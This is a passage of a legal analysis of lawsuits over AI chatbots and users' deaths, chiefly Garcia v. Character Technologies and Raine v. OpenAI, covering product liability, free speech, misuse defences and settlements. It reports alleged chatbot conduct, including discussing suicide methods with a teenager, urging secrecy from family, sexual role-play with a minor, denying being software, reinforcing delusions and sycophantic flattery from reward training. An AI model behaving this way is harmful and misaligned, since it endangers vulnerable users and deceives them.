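Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm its defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. The plaintiff therefore has to prove that the product was defective, which can be easier than proving how the company behaved internally.

American courts commonly use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The risk-benefit test asks whether the design's dangers outweigh its advantages, and the plaintiff usually has to identify a feasible alternative that would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test in the 2015 asbestos case *Aubin v. Union Carbide*. Plaintiffs in Florida may offer a safer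 alternative design as evidence but do not have to.

Conway applied neither test because she had no evidence to weigh. At a trial, Garcia could have argued that no parent who saw a 12+ rating would expect sexual role-play, or a character that denied being software. The company could have replied that people choose a companion app because its characters are lifelike. The risk-benefit test would have required a closer look at each feature. The alternatives and the last column in the table are guesses at what each side would have argued under that test.

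| Alleged defect | Possible safer design | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| No check of users' ages | An age check, with adults only or a restricted version for minors | Probably, unless he had got round it |
| No way to report a conversation | A reporting button, with staff who act on reports | Only if Sewell or someone who saw the chats had used it |
| Characters with human mannerisms, such as "Uhm" and a typing signal | Plainer replies and regular reminders that the character is software | Hard to say, since people can grow attached to a character they know is artificial |
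| No way to exclude indecent content | A filter that users or parents can set | It would have removed the sexual conversations, but perhaps not the attachment |

The age check is the strongest of the four, but a check that enforced the app's own rating would have let Sewell in, because he was 14. Garcia would also have had to show that the rating was wrong.

She would also have had to prove that the defect caused Sewell's death. His decline followed his first use of the app, which supports her claim. But adolescents also become depressed without chatbots, and the therapist had suspected another cause. Resampling the saved conversations with a safeguard added could have shown whether the chatbot's replies would change, but not how Sewell would have responded to different replies.

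### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning, even if nobody could have designed it better. The plaintiff must show that the missing warning was a proximate cause of the harm. In Florida, the claim fails if she ignored an existing warning or already knew the danger.

The defendants argued that Garcia had not described any habit of monitoring Sewell's technology, using parental controls or reading software warnings. Conway knew of no rule requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app and sought other help. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the internet-law scholar Goldman (2025) asks whether a warning would have reached Garcia, since her son was the one using the app. That is a fair question about a notice inside the app, but less so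 about the age rating in the app store, which parents can see without opening an account.

### The app and the "ideas or expressions" within it

All the product claims depended on whether Character.AI was a product, and the defendants called it a service. The Dispatch explains that courts have refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* as products in lawsuits over a killing and a suicide, because the alleged harm came from the ideas in the games.

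Conway relied on a Florida trial court's 2022 decision about the ride-hailing app Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design, not any message in it. She also cited a 2024 recommendation in a case about the dating app Grindr's lack of age detection, although the parties ended that case before the court adopted the recommendation.

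Garcia's complaint objected both to what the characters said about sex and suicide and to the features in the table above. Conway allowed the product claims so far as they arose from defects in the app, but not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

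The Lyft comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Lyft app could have distracted its driver whatever it displayed, whereas nobody claims that Character.AI would have harmed Sewell whatever its characters had said. Goldman builds on this difficulty by calling the line between design and content illusory, since one cannot explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. He also considers design itself a form of expression, so he thinks constitutional protection for speech should cover it too. In addition, he thinks product liability covers only physical goods, never online services.

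Garcia's lawyers called the defendants' approach "all or nothing" and argued that a product can have aspects of a service. In testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) blamed design choices such as a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A company can add or remove such a feature without deciding what any character says.

Goldman is probably right about some of the alleged defects and wrong about others. A missing age check is a matter of design rather than content, because an engineer could find and fix it without reading any conversations. A filter for indecent material does depend on content, because somebody has to decide which words are indecent. The human mannerisms are a mix of the two, since a typing signal is part of the interface but "Uhm" is text that the model produced. If the case had gone to trial, the jury would have needed instructions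 on which of these alleged defects it could consider, and the order gives little guidance on that.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, describes the ruling more broadly than Conway did. It presents the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product. Conway's wording covers defects in the app but not the ideas the model expresses, and expressing ideas is much of what a language model does.

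### Why the court would not yet call the output speech

The defendants' main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In their motion, as quoted by AEI, they argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims over "allegedly harmful speech", including speech that allegedly led minors to suicide. They relied on Character.AI users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers, and she thought the company was in a similar position. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage". The defendants had compared the chatbot to characters in video games and people on social media, both of which receive protection. She wanted to know how the chatbot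 was similar to them, since games are protected because they communicate ideas.

Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social-media moderation. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm carries out a human choice when a platform's owners write it to remove posts with a particular view, but that it is less clear that any person has chosen which views to exclude when the owners tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful". Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Garcia's lawyers had made a similar argument, contrasting "expressions of human volition" with an unpredictable system that people cannot fully examine or control.

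Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. He thinks the real uncertainty is who is speaking, and that the defendants created it by relying on the listeners' rights when they could have claimed their own right to publish. They may have avoided that claim because a company that treats a chatbot's words as its own speech will find it harder to disown them when they are false, as Air Canada tried to do. But relying on listeners' rights was awkward in this case, because the listener was a boy whom the words had allegedly harmed.

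The free-speech group FIRE supported an appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that without protection for AI output the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information that AI systems may provide. That danger is real for a chatbot that answers political questions, but it is less clear that an age check raises it. Libertarian Guide's commentary on the ruling, *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, disagrees with Conway's doubts about whether the output is speech and points out that she called it "expression" a few pages later. But it approves of how she limited the product claims, because claims about age checks and content controls avoid the speech defence.

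Goldman replies that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the Constitution forbids the government to require one. He wrote this in May 2025, with the qualifier "until we hear otherwise". In June, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. After that ruling, the Constitution no longer bars all mandatory age checks, but the case concerned sites with a large share of sexual material, so it does not decide whether a state may require them for companion chatbots.

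### Google as the alleged maker of a component

Google asked the court to dismiss it from the case because it neither sold nor ran Character.AI. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component, much as a brake manufacturer supplies a carmaker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

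Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, a conversational model, at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and Google employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The two men left that November to found Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property to the new company's model and, from 2023, had provided specialised computing power without which the product could not have existed.

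Conway held that Google's alleged contributions and close cooperation were enough at this stage to treat it as a component maker, though the use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have been. She also let the aiding-and-abetting claim continue, because the employees' research could show that Google actually knew of the danger. Google's services were tailored to Character Technologies, unlike the ordinary accounts Twitter had provided to terrorists in an earlier Supreme Court case.

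Goldman fears that any company that lets others build on its language model could now be strictly liable for the resulting products. The order is narrower than that, since it requires substantial participation in the integration. But if supplying customised computing counts towards such participation, the rule could cover many cloud providers. He also notes that Google had not yet had a chance to show what it or Character Technologies had done about the 2021 concerns, which might have changed the result.

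The component theory is also hard to reconcile with the limit on the product claims, because the defect that allegedly came from Google was the model's human-like manner, which consists mostly of words.

### How the databases coded the case

*Incident 826* in the AI Incident Database has 38 reports but only one set of classification labels, which a machine assigned using MIT's taxonomy. The labels are "Overreliance and unsafe use", with AI as the main cause, no intent, and timing after deployment. They do not fit together well, because "overreliance" suggests that the problem was how Sewell used the app, while the entity field names the AI as the cause. Neither label records the most important claim in court, that people at the company had chosen an unsafe design before he opened the app.

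The editors' description is more careful, using "reportedly" and "allegedly" and attributing the claim that safeguards were missing to the lawsuit. The record lists the company and its two founders, but not Google, as alleged developers, although the court let the component claim against Google continue.

The OECD monitor's machine-written entry, *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025), goes much further and calls the AI's role "direct and pivotal". The entry, which also covers a 16-year-old's death, labels that role differently from one news article to the next, as a direct link, an indirect link or a plausible contribution, even though many of the articles report the same story. No court had made a finding on cause when the entry appeared, and none did so later in Garcia's case.

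### What the ruling changed and what came later

The order required Character Technologies and Google to answer the complaint by 10 June 2025 and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the court had authority over the two founders. Conway refused to dismiss the founders for the time being, but allowed them to raise their objection to the court's authority again. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* incorrectly states that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping them in the case.

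Later events are harder to attribute.

| Date | Event | Link to the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The rating of 12 and over ends | None, because it came first |
| October 2024 | Character Technologies announces new safety features as Garcia sues | None, though the death and the suit probably mattered |
| November 2025 | The company bars under-18s from its chatbots | Possible, among several pressures |
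| January 2026 | Google and Character Technologies agree to settle with Garcia and four other families | Likely, but unproved |
| October 2026 | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy | Weak |

By the time Character.AI barred users under 18, lawmakers had held hearings, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry and other families had sued. The New York Times' *Google and Character.AI to Settle Lawsuit Over Teenager's Death* (2026) presents the bar as a response to these concerns in general. The ruling may have contributed even if the company would have imposed the bar without it. The bar resembles one of the remedies implied by the complaint, a higher minimum age, but that does not show that the old design was defective.

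The ruling gave both defendants a stronger reason to settle, because they now faced demands for internal documents and eventually a jury. In a filing on 7 January 2026, they and Garcia reported a mediated agreement "to resolve all claims", which was not yet final. The companies settled the other four suits the same week, in cases spread across Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Conway's order did not bind courts in other states, so the companies' wish to end all the litigation at once may have mattered as much as her reasoning. The agreement ended Garcia's case without a finding on whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and without a further ruling on the speech question.

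Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months later. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings describe legal costs as a contributing factor but show that the business was unsustainable even without them. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which could give the impression that the lawsuits had caused the bankruptcy.

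Character.AI would probably have needed a rescue even without the lawsuits, though they may have hastened its failure, for instance by discouraging investors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing Koebler's news site 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026, a combined $9.5 million or so a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At those costs, it would have lost about $4.2 million even in its best month, before any legal bills. In 2024, before the ruling, it had spent $13.8 million a month on computing alone.

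*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for Character.ai's app, brand and models, with a bid worth over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026.

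Under the sale terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. State attorneys general had told the court in October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, so this condition may result more from their demands than from Conway's order. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of older claims. Any family that has not yet settled may therefore have to share the sale proceeds with the company's other creditors, or try to recover from Google as the maker of a component.

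## ChatGPT, suicide and violence: the defence that the user misused the product

Garcia settled before any court had to decide whether a company can blame the user for the harm. OpenAI has raised that defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. No court has yet determined what caused his death.

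### The family's account

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that he was soon confiding in the chatbot about his anxiety and then about suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, encouraged him to keep his plans from his family and offered to help write a note. They blame the way OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model he was using.

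Some of the alleged defects are features that keep people talking, such as a memory that was on by default, human mannerisms and a tendency to agree. Another is that ChatGPT did not automatically stop conversations about self-harm. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have blocked them, just as ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. By their count, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation.

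The lawyers also object to changes in OpenAI's written rules for the model. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec, instructing the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. The model also "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, but still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

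Edelson PC describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording is narrower. It wouldn't cover a teenager writing that life feels meaningless, because that isn't a request for content that promotes self-harm. Some of what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam would have broken both the old rule and the new one. The family's better argument is probably that OpenAI instructed the model to stay in the conversation and had no safeguard outside the model to stop it when it failed.

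There are reasons for ChatGPT to keep talking with a user who mentions suicide. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's safety staff have said that users find a sudden cut-off jarring. Someone in crisis may also have nobody else to talk to at that moment. But OpenAI had options besides refusing abruptly or letting the conversation continue without limits. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust or a crisis line.

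### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", Adam's own use of the product had caused or contributed to it. OpenAI called that use "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. OpenAI said that Adam had broken three rules in its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for self-harm.

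OpenAI also cited Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and about people who had ignored his requests for help. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

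OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal. It wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted "selective portions" that needed more context. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

The referrals are important evidence, but they are compatible with the family's account. By Edelson PC's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so if every referral came with such a mention, roughly one mention in twelve included a referral. On the day the family sued, OpenAI itself wrote in a post that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breached its safeguards.

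### Foreseeable misuse and superseding cause

In California, as in most American states, a manufacturer must design for foreseeable uses of a product, including some misuses. A carmaker, for example, has to allow for speeding. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable to the manufacturer and should count as the sole cause of the harm.

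Breaking the terms of use is not enough to meet that standard. OpenAI had prohibited the use of ChatGPT for self-harm, written instructions on how the model should respond to suicidal users and trained it to refer them to helplines, so the company evidently expected such conversations. A 16-year-old's use without permission would also be hard to call unforeseeable when so many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that Adam worked around its safeguards, which is probably the company's best evidence of misuse. But developers know that users try this, so the evidence seems more useful for arguing that Adam shared the fault than as a complete defence.

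A superseding cause is a later act that the law treats as breaking the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Under California's jury instructions, a defendant who blames a third person must show that the person's act was a highly unusual response to the situation, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it caused an unforeseeable kind of harm. This version of the defence matters most when a user kills somebody else.

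Courts have special rules for suicide, which they traditionally regarded as the person's own voluntary act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse to die by suicide. If the person understood the act and could have resisted the impulse, the suicide counts as a separate cause and the careless defendant is not liable for the death. The court applied a less strict test for liability when the defendant had intended to cause serious distress.

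This could be the hardest part of the Raines' negligence claims, because psychiatric experts would have to reconstruct Adam's state of mind from messages and other people's memories. The family could argue instead that the safeguards were meant to prevent suicide, so his suicide can't excuse the safeguards' failure. OpenAI could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had advised. The family would answer that *Nally* was about a failure to help, whereas they allege that ChatGPT made things worse.

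OpenAI could use the evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts to argue that he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, in which case the product was not a but-for cause. It could also argue that he was more vulnerable than other users, but that is usually no defence, because a defendant whose conduct is otherwise wrongful is generally liable even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable. To succeed, OpenAI would therefore need more than proof that the risk existed before September 2024.

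The table shows how California law would divide the burden of proof.

| Question | Who must prove it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the product a "substantial factor" in the death? | The family | Full transcripts, medical history, testimony about his life outside ChatGPT |
| Was the design less safe than consumers expect? | The family | OpenAI's safety claims, test results, what parents understood |
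| Did the design's benefits outweigh its risks? | OpenAI, once the family shows that the design helped cause the death | Tests of other designs, and evidence on whether ending conversations helps or harms users |
| Was the misuse unforeseeable and the sole cause? | OpenAI | Internal reports showing how common such conversations were |
| Did Adam share the fault? | OpenAI | Proof that he understood the rules and deliberately got round the safeguards |

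A substantial factor must be more than trivial, and a factor does not usually qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The rule in the third row gives the family a significant advantage. In many states they would have to prove that a safer design was practical, but in California the manufacturer has to justify the design it chose.

### How shared fault reduces damages

A jury can also divide the fault between the two sides. California reduces an injured person's damages by their percentage of fault, however large, and in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) its Supreme Court extended this rule from negligence to strict product liability. If the injured person has died, their fault reduces what their family can recover. Adam was 16, so a jury would compare him with a reasonably careful person of the same age and experience, which makes it less likely to assign him a large share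 of the fault.

Suppose a jury values the family's loss at $10 million, with $1 million for financial losses and $9 million for the loss of their son's companionship. It assigns 70% of the fault to OpenAI, 20% to Adam and 10% to a third person who is not being sued. OpenAI could have to pay all of the financial losses except Adam's 20%, or $800,000. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of non-financial losses, so OpenAI would pay 70% of the $9 million, or $6.3 million, bringing its total to $7.1 million. If there were no third person and OpenAI's share were 80%, the total would be $8 million.

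OpenAI therefore has a reason to spread the blame, and its statement about people who ignored Adam may serve that purpose. Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists comparative fault, the legal term for dividing blame among parties, among the company's defences. A finding that Adam had misused ChatGPT could reduce the damages even if the jury also found the design defective.

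### What the design evidence can prove

The most useful technical evidence in the complaint comes from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4o scored 100% on tests that used a single prompt asking for self-harm instructions. OpenAI later published results for conversations with several turns, where it scored 73.5%. The drop suggests that OpenAI could infer little from the earlier score about how the model would behave with someone like Adam, who by March 2025 was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. The later test conversations were presumably harder than average, so the lower score doesn't mean that more than a quarter of ordinary conversations go wrong.

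Edelson PC also alleges that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to one week. That would help to show negligence. To connect it with Adam's death, the family would have to show that longer testing would have found the problem, which the conversation tests make plausible, and that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

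The lawyers' evidence on the February 2025 rule change is weaker. They report that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, with a tenfold rise in messages containing self-harm language. The new rules may have led him to use ChatGPT more, but a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons might also have done so. OpenAI could resample the saved conversations under the old rules, but as in Sewell's case, this would test only the chatbot's side of them.

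### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them when it should not. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a post that May, OpenAI explained what had probably gone wrong. During this kind of training, reward signals score a model's answers, and the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened its main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Small trials with users had looked good, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

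The model's insincere flattery was misalignment because OpenAI did not want it and it appeared across many conversations, which made it a disposition against the developer's intent. It was also a design flaw, because it came from how OpenAI had weighted the rewards and chosen its tests, and a feasible alternative existed, since the company could restore the previous version within days.

Edelson PC quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence of the design that harmed Adam. But OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April, which came two weeks after Adam died and so cannot have contributed to his death. The episode shows that user approval can push a model towards flattery and that OpenAI wasn't measuring the problem. The family would still need separate evidence that the earlier version was sycophantic in its conversations with Adam.

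The two labels are harder to combine in Adam's case. His family's lawyers write that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". If so, it had a design flaw but was not misaligned, because it was doing what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI says its safeguards weaken in long conversations, which suggests that the model departed from its instructions. That could be misalignment or a lack of reliability. The Decoder quotes an OpenAI developer who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". A product-liability jury would not have to choose between these labels, because it could find the design defective on either account.

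### More than a million users a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI then reported. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

The estimate is a base rate, meaning how often something occurs in a group, though it is sometimes used as evidence against ChatGPT. The observed number would be 1.2 million cases of suicidal planning a week whether ChatGPT had raised it, lowered it or had no overall effect. If the same group would have had 1 million cases without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT added 200,000. If there would have been 1.4 million, it prevented 200,000, and if there would have been 1.2 million, it made no overall difference.

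A second figure has the same problem. Altman told an interviewer in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He calculated this by multiplying the world's weekly suicides, which he put at about 15,000, by 10%, the share of the world's population that used ChatGPT. The estimate assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that rate.

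The base rate does not help OpenAI much either. Even if ChatGPT prevents more deaths than it causes, it may have contributed to Adam's. The estimate does show that suicidal users are a foreseeable part of ChatGPT's audience, which weakens the claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. Better evidence on causation could come from OpenAI's trials, in which it gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. If signs of suicidal planning became more common with one version, differences between the users would be unlikely to explain it.

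### When the victim never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates have sued separately. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions. According to Fortune (2025), the estate's lawyers say that Soelberg was already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after OpenAI had introduced a new version. They therefore accept that he was already at risk, and argue that the product increased that risk.

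The misuse defence works differently in the suits brought by Soelberg's estate and his mother's estate. If Soelberg misused ChatGPT, his share of the fault could reduce what his estate recovers. His mother did nothing wrong, so OpenAI cannot reduce her estate's damages by blaming her. It would have to argue that the killing was a superseding cause, or that her son bore most of the fault.

OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's suit because a case about the death of his mother, Adams, was already pending in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in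 a way that caused her son's suicide. Courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the two deaths, even with the same model and transcripts.

In this ruling, the judge decided only that the federal case need not wait for the other one. The law firm Hagens Berman, which represents the Soelberg estate, lists the ruling on its website under the heading "Motion to Dismiss Denied". The heading is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the judge had found the claims legally sound.

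The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 raises the question of duty more directly. Two people died and six were wounded. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. According to PBS, Joshi's lawyers argue that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

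In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether OpenAI could have known depends partly on facts, such as what the messages contained and whether any system or employee reviewed them. The duty to warn is a legal question, and OpenAI could win on it even if the messages were alarming.

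People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires a therapist to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. A Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991, and a shooter's victims may not be identifiable in advance. Joshi could also rely on the rule Conway applied in Garcia's case, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. She would have to show that ChatGPT increased the danger, for instance by giving the gunman help he would not easily have found elsewhere.

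A duty to report users would also have drawbacks. ChatGPT receives many violent messages from novelists, angry people and worried relatives, and a system that reported every suspicious one would send police to innocent users. It could also discourage people in distress from describing what they feel. Joshi's case is stronger if it rests on what ChatGPT told the gunman than on OpenAI's failure to call the police.

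### The states' claims of deception

Nine states have sued OpenAI on a different basis. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, claiming that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn of its dangers (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in those eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety.

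A deception claim depends on whether the company's statements were likely to mislead people. State consumer laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties without proving that the product injured anyone, so a state could win even if no court found that ChatGPT had caused a death. A state seeking refunds for customers might also have to show that the statements led them to sign up. Adam's state of mind, which is central to his family's case, would hardly matter.

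The test results could therefore be more damaging in these suits than in *Raine*. A state only needs to compare OpenAI's public claims with what the company knew about long conversations. The states also object that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". That objection is awkward for OpenAI, which defeated Walters's defamation suit partly by showing how often it had warned users about errors.

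Some allegations go beyond deception. Florida accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, a claim that does require a link to the violence. Florida's attorney general had announced a criminal investigation in April 2026. Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Particle lists it among OpenAI's defences in *Raine*.

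The main dispute is over who provided ChatGPT's replies. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and ChatGPT composes new sentences. OpenAI could still argue that the model only responds to users' prompts and draws on text that other people wrote. That defence looks stronger for a passage quoted from a website than for personal advice to a teenager.

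Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over the design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat feature displaying users' speed encouraged the speeding that killed their sons. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as a publisher. The claim in *Raine* about the missing automatic stop is similar, but the claims about what ChatGPT said to Adam are closer to treating OpenAI as a publisher.

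Stan's survey of AI lawsuits refers to decisions that denied chatbots this protection, but by early December 2026 no judge seems to have ruled on it in the cases described here. Joshi's lawyers also expect OpenAI to claim immunity, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*. In October 2026 Joshi told the court that the separate free-speech defence does not protect OpenAI either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

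### Twelve cases before one judge

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, combined twelve suits against OpenAI into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covers both *Raine* and the suit for Suzanne Adams's estate. The plaintiffs in those two suits had opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. Murphy paused all twelve suits until a judge was assigned to run the proceeding, and blocked new challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

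Coordination lets one judge manage the shared evidence, such as how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o, though the causes can still differ between cases. The plaintiffs seeking coordination alleged the same design features in each case, but one user was a teenager with earlier suicidal thoughts and another was a man with paranoid delusions. A finding that GPT-4o was defective could help every plaintiff, but each would still have to show that the defect contributed to their own loss.

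| Case | Harm at issue | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | A user's suicide | In JCCP 5431 |
| Adams's estate | A user's killing of his mother | In JCCP 5431 |
| Soelberg's estate | The same user's suicide | Continuing in federal court since April 2026 |
| Joshi | A shooting by an alleged user | OpenAI's motion to dismiss contested in October 2026 |
| Nine states | Mainly deception about safety | Filed in June and October 2026 |

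Four more private suits, filed in October, were expected to join the coordinated proceeding. None of these cases seems to have gone to trial by early December 2026.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to receive such alerts, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The tests address the weakness the company described on the day the Raines sued.

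The suit was probably one reason for the changes, but regulators were also putting pressure on OpenAI. Center for Humane Technology records that in September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company about Adam's death, and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about their chatbots' effects on children. The family's lawyers call the changes cosmetic, because parents have to find and turn on the controls and OpenAI has not restored the old refusal rule. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company would relax some of the restrictions it had introduced for mental-health reasons.

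Whether a jury could hear about these changes depends on the claim. California doesn't allow later repairs as proof of negligence, because that could discourage companies from making them. But its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not cover strict product liability. The Raines could therefore use the parental controls in a strict liability claim to show that a safer design was feasible. They would still have to persuade the jury that the controls would have made a difference to Adam.

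### How a database would code the death

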